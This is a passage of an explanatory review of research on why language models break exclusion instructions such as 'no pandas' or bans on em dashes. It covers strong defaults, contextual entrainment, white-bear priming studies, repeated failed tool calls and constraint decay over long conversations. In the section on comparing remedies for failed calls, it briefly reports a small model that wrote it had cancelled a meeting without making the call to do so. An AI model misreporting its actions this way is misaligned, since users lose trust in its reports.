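In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. The exclusion had apparently made the internal state more favourable to the excluded word. This result may not be representative of failures in general. Rana took equal numbers of failures and successes from each range of P0 where possible, but 438 of the 624 failures had a P0 of at least 0.8, so the patched sample overrepresents failures with a low P0, where a rise in probability was most common.

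### Which patterns distinguish failures

Attending more to the named word than to "Do not" can't explain why some exclusions fail. The model did so in 90% of failures, but Rana found the same pattern in 93% of successes. Looking at the failures alone would make the pattern seem like clear evidence of priming.

Comparing the word's probability with and without the exclusion distinguished failures from successes better. The exclusion raised the probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. These rates imply that it did so in about 410 prompts, and that the model failed on 41% of those prompts and 22% of the rest. The definition of failure probably inflates this difference too, since a failure requires a high P1.

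In some of the remaining failures, the exclusion lowered the word's probability, but not enough. The reduction was more than 0.1 in 39.9% of all failures and between 0 and 0.1 in another 32.9%. Even the smaller reductions don't show that the model ignored the exclusion. If the word's probability without the exclusion (P0) is 0.999, lowering its logit by 4 reduces the probability only to about 0.95.

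Most failures therefore fit the strong-default explanation better than priming, at least in this one model and with one-word answers. These results come from the current version of the study. Rana reran every experiment after finding serious errors in the first version. The original measure of P0 counted overlapping spellings more than once and then capped the total at 1. The patching code reused internal states that earlier patches had altered, and the logit lens applied normalisation twice at the last layer. Rana had also left out the model's chat format, calculated confidence intervals as if the 16 answers to a prompt were independent, and failed to apply a stated minimum for P0. The first version also classified failures without checking how often the same patterns appeared in successes. Anyone quoting the study should check that the figures come from the corrected version.

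### Default libraries and languages

P0 is harder to measure for a whole program, but a rough estimate is the share of programs that import a library when the prompt doesn't mention it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured this share for eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution, and the prompts asked for code that used an external library.

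All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other libraries. The models used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't include it. Pandas appeared in answers to 58% of tasks, while Polars, a newer library with similar functions, never appeared.

When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, five of the models each imported pandas in all 100 answers. GPT-4o-mini did so in 27 and DeepSeek-LLM in none. An instruction such as "no pandas" would have to change every answer from some models and none from another, so their lapse rates can't be compared fairly without knowing how often each model imports pandas by default.

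The models also defaulted to Python where it was a poor choice. Twist and colleagues described five projects that needed high performance, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, which is designed for such work. When the models were asked which languages would be best, their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so a model's recommendations are a poor guide to what it writes.

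However, strong defaults aren't always hard to change. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four more recent coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, on six choices between equally workable ways to write code, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no relevant examples in the project, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. But when all the existing code used the other option, they used it too in 359 of 360 trials. The task description also told them to follow existing conventions, so the code was not the only influence.

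Existing code can also become the default that an instruction must overcome. The researchers filled the project with one option and gave the agents a rule that requested the other and stated that the request took priority. Two of the agents produced working code with the requested option in 59 of 60 trials, and in none without the rule. This is encouraging for someone who wants to keep pandas out of a project that already uses it, although the rules told the agents what to do rather than what to avoid, and switching from a number to text is much easier than replacing a library.

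*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested actual bans. In the main experiment, models received six constraints per task, including two that Tang had judged in advance to go against their habits. The models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the unusual ones. Most of the failures came from two web-page tasks in which models kept putting the page's styles directly in the code instead of in a separate file. In one of those tasks, another constraint required the whole program to fit in a single file, so five of the failures reflect contradictory instructions.

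In a smaller experiment, one of Anthropic's Opus models received eight bans on common Python tools, each with a suggested replacement. In nine runs per ban, it broke the ban on the `urllib` library every time and never broke the other seven. It used the replacement for connecting to websites, as instructed, but still imported a part of `urllib` that splits web addresses into pieces. Tang suggests this part was more deeply embedded in the model's usual approach, although the model may also have read the ban too narrowly. Without knowing how often the model uses each tool when nothing is banned, we can't tell whether the other seven bans overcame strong defaults or weak ones.

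### Forbidding whatever the model has just used

Researchers can ensure that a ban opposes a model's default by seeing what the model does first and then forbidding it. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this method *denial prompting*. GPT-4 solved a programming problem and listed the techniques in its solution, such as loops or recursion. The researchers picked one at random, banned it and asked for a new solution. They repeated this up to five times, keeping all earlier bans in force. One resulting problem, which *CreativityPrism* (2025) reproduces, forbids for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples.

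Lu and colleagues then tested several models on 199 problems with these accumulated bans. The table shows the results for GPT-4:

| Bans | Problems | Solutions respecting every ban | Solutions passing the tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 75.4% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 198 | 46.0% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 194 | 33.0% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 176 | 26.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 97 | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

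Some of this decline is expected because each added ban is another chance to fail. If GPT-4 had respected each ban independently 75.4% of the time, it would have respected all five in about 24% of cases. It did so in only 14.4%, which suggests that the bans also made one another harder to follow. For instance, a program without if statements may need a loop to do the same job, and some combinations of bans may have left no reasonable solution.

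The scoring may also have exaggerated the decline. GPT-4 itself checked the solutions for banned techniques, and each additional ban gave it another chance to report a technique that wasn't there. In a pilot test it found 94% of the banned techniques that a human programmer identified, but that figure doesn't measure how often it made false reports.

The more recent *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of impossible combinations of bans. A model adds bans aimed at its previous solution, but keeps a new ban only if it can then find a working solution within a few attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, still solved fewer than 60% of the resulting problems. Failures can come from faulty code as well as broken bans, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model broke a ban.

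Wang and colleagues also measured how much a model's solution under the bans differed from its solution without them. Larger Qwen2.5 models solved more problems than smaller ones, but their solutions under the bans differed no more from their usual ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that larger models concentrate more on common patterns. If so, increasing a model's size could strengthen its defaults even as it makes the model more capable. Letting models reason before answering improved results on these problems, perhaps because it let them consider alternatives to their first solution.

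### How a reward created a default

A preference for pandas could come simply from the amount of pandas code in the training data. Later training can also create unexpected defaults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

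OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI also found that, in 76.2% of the training datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task.

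The reward applied only when the model had been told to be nerdy. But as the creatures became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that fine-tuning the model on its own answers reinforced the habit of mentioning them, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

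OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It had already begun training GPT-5.5 by then, so it added a ban to the model's instructions in Codex, its coding assistant. Willison (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This instruction relies on the model to judge relevance, whereas a decoding ban would make the words impossible to generate.

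The ban also leaves the model's tendency to mention the creatures in place, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned them despite the ban, so the case shows how training can create a default, but not how well an instruction overcomes it.

### The em dash

The em dash provides better evidence, because there is a test of how well several models obey a ban on it. In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that ChatGPT kept the dash even when asked to remove it from a particular sentence. In November 2025, Engadget reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations.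 He did not promise that ChatGPT would stop using them by default.

The origin of the em dash habit is uncertain. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that models learn to separate ideas with dashes from text in Markdown, a simple web formatting language, and that later training strengthens or weakens the tendency. The evidence that the habit comes from Markdown is weak. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version produced none. The evidence that later training matters is stronger, since models from different companies vary widely. Without any restriction, twelve models averaged between zero and 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 3.2 in a small sample of published essays.

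Freeburg then asked four of the models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics, under three sets of instructions. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Model | No restriction | No Markdown formatting | No Markdown or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

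The ban reduced GPT-4.1's em dashes by about two thirds. But if the remaining dashes fell at random, only about 2% of its 1,000-word essays would contain none, compared with about 21% for DeepSeek V3. An em dash may be unlikely at any one point, but a long answer has hundreds of places for one. Even a modest default can therefore cause frequent lapses in long answers, whereas Rana's one-word answers gave the model only one chance to lapse.

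GPT-5.4's perfect score is less impressive because it seldom used em dashes anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 used them about as often as DeepSeek V3 when unrestricted, but avoided them completely when told to, including in a further test with essays of up to 5,000 words. How often a model does something by default therefore doesn't determine whether it can stop on request, and training seems to affect the two separately.

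Freeburg ran these tests in February and March 2026 without custom instructions, so they don't directly check Altman's fix. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the default remains. In June 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) still described the em dash as a common connector in text from ChatGPT and Claude. This is compatible with the fix, which may work for users who ask for no em dashes while everyone else still sees them.

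## How naming an option can make it more likely

A user normally has to name pandas to exclude it, so priming may make the library more likely even as "no" makes it less likely. The two effects would add in the logit. For example, if naming pandas raised its logit by 3 and "no" lowered it by 5, the exclusion would lower the logit by 2 overall. If "no" lowered it by only 2, the exclusion would raise the logit by 1. Comparing answers with and without the exclusion shows only the combined effect, so when an exclusion looks weak, "no" may still have a strong effect that priming mostly cancels.

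The usual comparison is with experiments that the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987. People who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it, and later thought of it more than people who had been free to do so from the start. Wegner's *ironic process theory* explains this by proposing that the mind keeps checking for the forbidden thought and so keeps it active, especially when someone is stressed or busy with something else.

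The analogy with Wegner's white bear experiment may mislead, because his volunteers failed by thinking of the bear, whereas a user who excludes pandas cares about what the assistant writes. Someone who can't stop thinking of a white bear can still easily avoid saying "white bear". Models also tend to repeat words from their context when nobody has forbidden anything, so the effort of suppressing a thought may not be needed to explain why they mention an excluded option.

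### Words in the context become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this tendency contextual entrainment and said they meant no comparison with human psychology. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on unfinished factual statements, such as "Greece is located on the continent of". They recorded the logits for the next token, first with the statement alone and then with other text in front of it. The added text was a true statement of the same type ("Japan is in Asia"), a true statement about something else, a false statement ("Japan is in Africa") or a single random word, such as "Promotion".

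All of these additions raised the logit of the word they introduced, and the instruction-tuned model showed the effect too. The words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. For probabilities this small, that is like adding about 2.3 to 4.6 to the logit. Even random words became more likely, so the word doesn't need to be relevant. But meaning still mattered, because false statements had a larger effect than true ones.

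A hundredfold increase raises a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.1, so the word would still rarely appear. A boost would matter more for an option the model already favours. If pandas had a probability of 0.3, multiplying its odds by 10 would raise that probability to about 0.81. However, the boost may be smaller for likely words, which the study mostly didn't test.

Researchers already knew that models copy sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model tends to continue with "B". Entrainment makes "B" more likely even without a second "A". In the running example, the word before "pandas" in the user's instruction is "no", so when the assistant writes `import`, only entrainment can make `pandas` more likely. But if the conversation also contains code with `import pandas`, writing `import` again repeats the start of that sequence, and both tendencies make `pandas`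 more likely.

### Finding and disabling the responsible heads

Niu and colleagues suspected that certain attention heads cause entrainment. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, too many to test in every combination, so they gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by one or zero, and used training to find good settings. The training aimed to raise the logit of the correct answer relative to that of the distracting word while disabling as few heads as possible. Because this kind of training requires settings that can change gradually, the method used a smooth, randomised version of the on-off switch to calculate each adjustment.

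For questions about capital cities, the method selected 36 heads. On questions it had not used in training, the results were:

| Condition | Average rank of the distracting word | Lead of the correct answer, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | 1,757 | 10.8 |
| Distracting text | 38 | 7.7 |
| Distracting text, 36 heads disabled | 1,290 | 13.2 |

Disabling the heads therefore removed most of the effect. It lowered performance on spelling and translation tasks by no more than about three percentage points, so these heads don't seem essential for using the context in general.

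This isn't a simple way to turn the effect off, because other types of question needed different sets of between 30 and 110 heads. The correct capital also had an average rank of 1 in all three conditions, so although the distracting text made other words more likely, it rarely if ever changed the top answer.

### Whole sentences and larger models

However, entrainment can change answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a sentence before a question and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat that sentence. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token rose by 2.02, making a typical token about 7.5 times as likely.

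Liu and Chu then let the models answer freely. Without any added text, the models answered 74.1% of factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.9% when the question followed a true sentence about something else, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. It fell to 46.5% after a false sentence about the subject of the question, although the models may have treated that sentence as evidence rather than just copied from it. Instruction-tuned models lost less accuracy than their base versions, and the tuned Mistral 7B lost none after the true sentence.

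Liu and Chu also found a set of heads, between 2% and 4% of the total, that contributed to entrainment across many types of question. Disabling them reduced the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

It is less clear whether larger models are more or less prone to entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the single-word test on seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They modelled the logit boost E for a model with N parameters as

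E(N) = a × N^b.

For false statements, b was −0.33, and the boost fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. For random words, b was 0.22, and the boost rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia, another family of models, showed the same two trends. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no statement for the model to reject.

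An exclusion such as "no pandas" doesn't quite match either case, because it makes no factual claim but names something relevant to the task. The closest match is probably a true statement on a related subject, for which the boost fell from 7.06 to 3.90. If so, naming an excluded option would boost it less in larger models, but the evidence comes from Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, older base models that weren't trained to follow instructions.

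Liu and Chu also found that the rise for statements of opinion shrank only modestly with size in the Qwen3 family, from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion one. For false factual sentences it grew slightly with size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single words. The measures and models differ, so the results may not conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that larger models will solve the problem.

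### Naming something in order to forbid it

None of these experiments included a prohibition. They show that naming a word can raise its probability, but not whether a prohibition that names the word raises or lowers that probability overall.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that prohibitions cause a rebound like the one Wegner described. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts that introduce a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for something about a trip to Paris without mentioning the Eiffel Tower. After the extra text, they measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next. They found a rebound straight after the ban, and it was strongest when the extra text was about the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

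The result depends heavily on the baseline. Mann and colleagues define the rebound after extra text of length ℓ as

log₂ p(word | ℓ) − average log₂ p(word | longest texts).

Because the prompts with the longest texts contain the same ban, a positive value means that the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. Entrainment that fades with distance would produce this pattern even if the prompt had named the Eiffel Tower without forbidding it. Showing that a ban backfires requires a comparison with a prompt that has no ban. Mann and colleagues included such prompts in their design, but their main rebound results use the long-text baseline.

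They also disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that suppressed the word most strongly were around layers 8 to 13, and those that promoted it most strongly were around layers 12 to 17. This supports the idea that a ban triggers both suppression and promotion of the word, whichever is stronger.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared bans with prompts that never named the word. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 136 writing tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", each in five versions:

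| Version | Example of the added instruction | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Never named | None | 10.0% |
| Requested | "Include white bear in the description" | 48.3% |
| Banned by name | "Do not mention white bear" | 0% |
| Banned by description | A ban on alluding to a large white arctic mammal | 0% |
| Something else banned | "Do not mention flowers" | 12.3% |

Going by these figures, the ban more than cancelled any effect of naming the word. The zeros may be misleading, though, because Ramnauth and Scassellati left answers that used a banned word out of their analyses of suppression. If they did so before making this count, the result would be zero no matter how often the model used a banned word.

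Ramnauth and Scassellati mainly studied the model's internal states, training simple classifiers to detect each concept from them. The classifiers' scores were usually highest when the prompt requested the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and much lower when it didn't mention the concept. In layer 3, for example, the average score at the last position was 0.67 with a ban and 0.39 without any mention. Bans scored slightly higher than requests at only a few layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the results do not show ironic rebound in Wegner's sense, which would require a ban to activate the concept more than a request does.

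A ban should leave some trace in a model's computation, because the model can't avoid white bears without some information about what to avoid. Many of the scores also average over all the tokens, apparently including those that name the concept, so a classifier could score well just by detecting the name. The version that bans a description instead of a name avoids this problem and still scored well above the version with no mention, but the description also identifies the animal.

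The banned concept may also influence the rest of the answer, which matters more to users. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. When they banned self-harm, for instance, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. Such answers may be what the user wanted, and the average difference in similarity was only 0.012. Still, a drift towards related ideas could help explain why models suggest disguised variants of an excluded option, such as Modin in place of pandas.

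The findings of the two white bear studies can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Mann and colleagues show that a forbidden word is more likely shortly after the ban than much later, while Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that it is still less likely than if the prompt had never named it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, too, the exclusion raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Bans therefore seem to backfire outright in only a minority of cases, but priming may weaken many of the others. Neither white bear study measures how much priming weakens a ban, which would require prompts that mention the word neutrally.

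### Telling Claude not to think about a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a 2025 Anthropic test that was closer to Wegner's original experiment. Researchers asked nine Claude models to write out a particular sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. They then measured how closely each model's internal states matched a direction associated with that word, using other unrelated words as a baseline.

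In every model, the match was stronger when the instruction was to think about the word than when it was not to think about it. Even with the instruction not to, the match was still above the baseline in most models. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order, but these results come from much larger commercial models.

The researchers also tested whether positive or negative wording near the word was enough to cause the difference. The difference was much smaller, or absent, between statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. The models were therefore responding to the request in the prompt as well as to its wording.

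In Claude 3 models, the word's trace remained above the baseline in the final layer, where it could still affect the output. In Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model tested, the trace had faded to the baseline by that layer. If it also fades when a user forbids a word, newer models may keep track of the word without becoming more likely to write it. This is a guess, because *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used only a few prompt templates, and the task was to copy a fixed sentence, which gave the word little chance to appear.

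### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a user rejects something the assistant has written, its full text usually stays in the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a similar situation, in which a model makes a *tool call* (a written command for another program) that fails. The software that runs the model normally adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The error message should discourage the model from repeating the call.

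Gumaan tested six small instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one setting, the models used simulated office tools for tasks such as finding contacts or writing files. In another, three of the models repaired short Python programs. Gumaan created failed attempts by introducing errors into correct ones, and gave every model the same failed attempts so that models of different sizes were compared on the same mistakes.

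The main measure is the *corrective gain*,

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, error),

where a is the failed call and C is the context before it. A positive G would mean that recording the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. On the office tasks G was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4. The probability of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average.

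Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call with the probabilities of the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. This share is not the rate at which the models repeated the call, because they could also write something else. When they always picked the most probable next token, they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never produced an exact repeat, although their probabilities moved in the same direction.

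### Copying or misunderstanding

The models might have repeated the call because they misunderstood the error message, or because the call was there to copy. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that only acknowledged the call. The total increase then splits into two parts:

−G = copying term + meaning term,

copying term = log P(a | C, a, neutral) − log P(a | C),

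meaning term = log P(a | C, a, error) − log P(a | C, a, neutral).

On the office tasks, the copying term averaged 14.5 and the meaning term 2.8, so copying accounted for about 83% of the increase. The meaning term would have been negative if the error messages had discouraged repetition, but it was positive, perhaps because the messages often repeated the tool's name and inputs. In program repair, the error messages did push the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the copying effect was much larger. For SmolLM2-360M, the copying term was 71.0 and the meaning term was −0.7.

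Other variations also suggest copying. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had no clear effect on the log-probability of the failed call. Quoting the call again inside the error message raised it by 0.7, and recording the same failure twice raised it by 3.3. Replacing the recorded call with a different failed call lowered the original call's log-probability by 13.7. Copying also raised the log-probability of the correct call, because it shared many tokens with the failed one, but by only 4.3 on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

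### Comparing the remedies

Gumaan tried several ways to stop the model from repeating failed calls. One added an instruction not to repeat them. Another replaced the failed call and its error with a short description of what went wrong. A third, a decoding ban, blocked the last token of a failed call once the model had written everything before it, so a corrected call could still begin the same way. The last deleted the failed attempt.

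On the fixed test cases, the instruction changed the log-probability of repeating the call by 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the call with the description removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than from explaining the error.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, with up to six steps for each. A task counts as ending in a loop if the model repeated itself and then ran out of steps.

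| Remedy | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Tasks ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description without the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Decoding ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and decoding ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleting the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

With so few tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. There is fairly strong evidence that the decoding ban reduces repetition, but the effects of the instruction and of the description used alone are uncertain.

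Deleting the failed call was clearly the worst remedy for repetition. It restored the context that had led to the call, and because the model always picked the most probable next token, it made the same call again. Random sampling would presumably reduce this problem. A description of the failed call works better because it changes the context without giving the model the call to copy.

The decoding ban stopped the model from writing a particular string but didn't necessarily lead it to a better approach. In one task, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra input. Neither the ban nor the description increased the number of tasks solved. The model often failed for other reasons, such as writing that it had cancelled a meeting instead of making the call to do so. The instruction did seem to help the model solve more tasks, though Gumaan couldn't identify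 why.

### From failed calls to rejected options

A failed call differs from an exclusion because an error message doesn't forbid anything. The "do not repeat" instruction comes closer, but it covers failed calls in general rather than one named option, as "no pandas" does. The results are most relevant when a user rejects code that the assistant has already written. If that code stays in the conversation, the model can copy from it even if the user clearly objects. The same process could contribute to relapse, because earlier answers that complied with a request the user later withdrew also remain in the context.

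A model can correct a failed call from a description that doesn't quote it, but it can't avoid pandas if it is told only that the user has ruled out some library. Deleting the rejected code and keeping a single "no pandas" might be a reasonable compromise, though Gumaan didn't test it. The model would still know what to avoid, and the name would appear fewer times in the context.

The size of the models is the main reason for caution. Within the SmolLM2 family, the average increase in the log-probability of the failed call fell from 23.9 in the smallest model to 13.9 in the largest. If the trend across all six models continued, the increase would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Much larger models can sometimes overcome a strong precedent. Two of the recent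 coding agents in *Precedent or Intent?* did so almost every time, although their rules named the option to use, not the one to avoid.

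## Long conversations, many constraints and withdrawn requests

People often attribute lapses late in a conversation to the model's limited attention, which can mean several things. The exclusion may lose influence as more text follows it, or it may compete with many other instructions, wherever they appear. The software that runs the model may have cut or summarised the early turns, so that the model no longer receives the exclusion. The model may also still be acting on an earlier request that the user has withdrawn.

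### Distance from the instruction

In 2024, researchers began to test instructions that apply throughout a dialogue. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two of these tests. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images for up to 20 turns, while the user gradually added up to six lasting requirements about the form of the answers. The share of requirements met, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. In Multi-IF, scores declined within three turns, with OpenAI's o1-preview falling from 87.7% to 70.7%.

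Both tests added requirements as the dialogue grew, so neither shows the effect of distance alone. In MMMT-IF, however, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share met by 22.3 percentage points on average. The models could therefore meet many of the requirements they had been missing, and part of their difficulty was in using instructions scattered over earlier turns.

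*SEQUOR* separates the effects of distance and number more carefully. The researchers ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each with eleven models, ten of them open. They took constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" from real chats and discarded those that small models usually satisfied without being asked, leaving only constraints that go against what models tend to do. An answer counts as successful only if it satisfies every constraint in force at that turn.

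| Constraints in force | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, then two more added at intervals | 63% |
| Up to three, added or replaced at random | 27% |

Even a single constraint lost much of its effect. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one constraint, but 25% with three present from the start and 40% when they accumulated.

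The 63% fall overstates the effect of adding constraints gradually, because the number of constraints in those conversations also rose from one to three. A fairer comparison is with the conversations that had three constraints from the start, looking only at turns where all three applied. Accuracy was still lower in the gradual version, so the same number of constraints was harder for the models to follow when they were introduced at different times.

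In another version, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its level at the first turn, even 40 turns into the conversation. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, so something besides the instruction's age also affects it. The abandoned constraints may interfere with the current one, and the model may copy its earlier answers that broke a constraint.

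A judge model scored the answers. In a check, it accepted only 88.3% of answers written to comply and rejected 98.8% of those written to break a constraint, so the accuracy figures are probably a little too low. This bias is unlikely to explain the decline, because the judge assessed each turn separately.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models don't keep drifting further from their instructions as a conversation goes on. They gave three open models and GPT-4.1 the same conversations and compared their probabilities for the next tokens. The divergence at turn t is

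D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t),

where q_t is the distribution of the model being tested and p_t is that of GPT-4.1. In one task, the models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. In both, the divergence fluctuated around a fairly stable level. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, the average divergence fell by between 6% and 12%.

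Dongre and colleagues also claim that something pulls the models back towards this level. They fitted the line

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t

and found a negative b for every model, which means that a high divergence tended to fall at the next turn. But b would be about −1 even if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, because an unusually high draw is normally followed by a lower one. The estimates without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, so they don't show that anything corrects the model. The same analysis put the stable level for Llama 3.1 70B slightly higher with reminders than without, at 15.7 compared with 14.8.

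These results are compatible with the decline in *SEQUOR*. The conversations were much shorter than those in *SEQUOR*, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in many ways without breaking an instruction, or could start using pandas while staying equally close to GPT-4.1.

Distance in tokens may matter as well as distance in turns. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a test in which models must find a fact in a long text when the question shares no key words with that fact. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half as high as they did on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. A request for monthly totals also shares no words with "no pandas", so the model can't rely much on wording to connect the two.

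### The number of constraints

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models were almost perfect up to 150 words or more, while others declined steadily or dropped sharply after the first few dozen. Most errors were omissions. When the list had 150 to 200 words, the models were also more likely to miss those late in the list than those near the beginning.

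Those limits are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a larger vocabulary. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in tests of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750.

Every instruction in both tests required a word, and none forbade one. This matters because ignoring the two kinds of instruction has different effects. Suppose that a model overlooks an instruction with probability f and otherwise obeys it, and that a word would appear in a share d of its answers without any instruction. The errors are then

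required word missing: f × (1 − d),

forbidden word present: f × d.

Suppose a model overlooks an instruction 30% of the time (f = 0.3) and uses a particular word 2% of the time by default (d = 0.02). It will omit the word 29.4% of the time when the word is required, but use it only 0.6% of the time when it is forbidden, because it rarely uses the word even when it overlooks the ban. If the model is told to avoid a library that appears in 90% of its programs, the same rate of overlooking instructions would lead it to use the library 27% of the time. Adding instructions should therefore cause the most violations when an exclusion opposes a strong default.

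Tests that include bans fit this account. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints of 36 kinds, all checked by programs. With k constraints in the prompt, the average chance of satisfying any one of them was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

which falls from 72% for a single constraint to about 41% for eight. But the models avoided a forbidden word in about 90% of all checks, and with eight or more constraints they kept 89% of their success rate with one. The ban on digits also held up well, at 83%. The constraints that suffered most required the model to keep count of something, such as the number of sentences.

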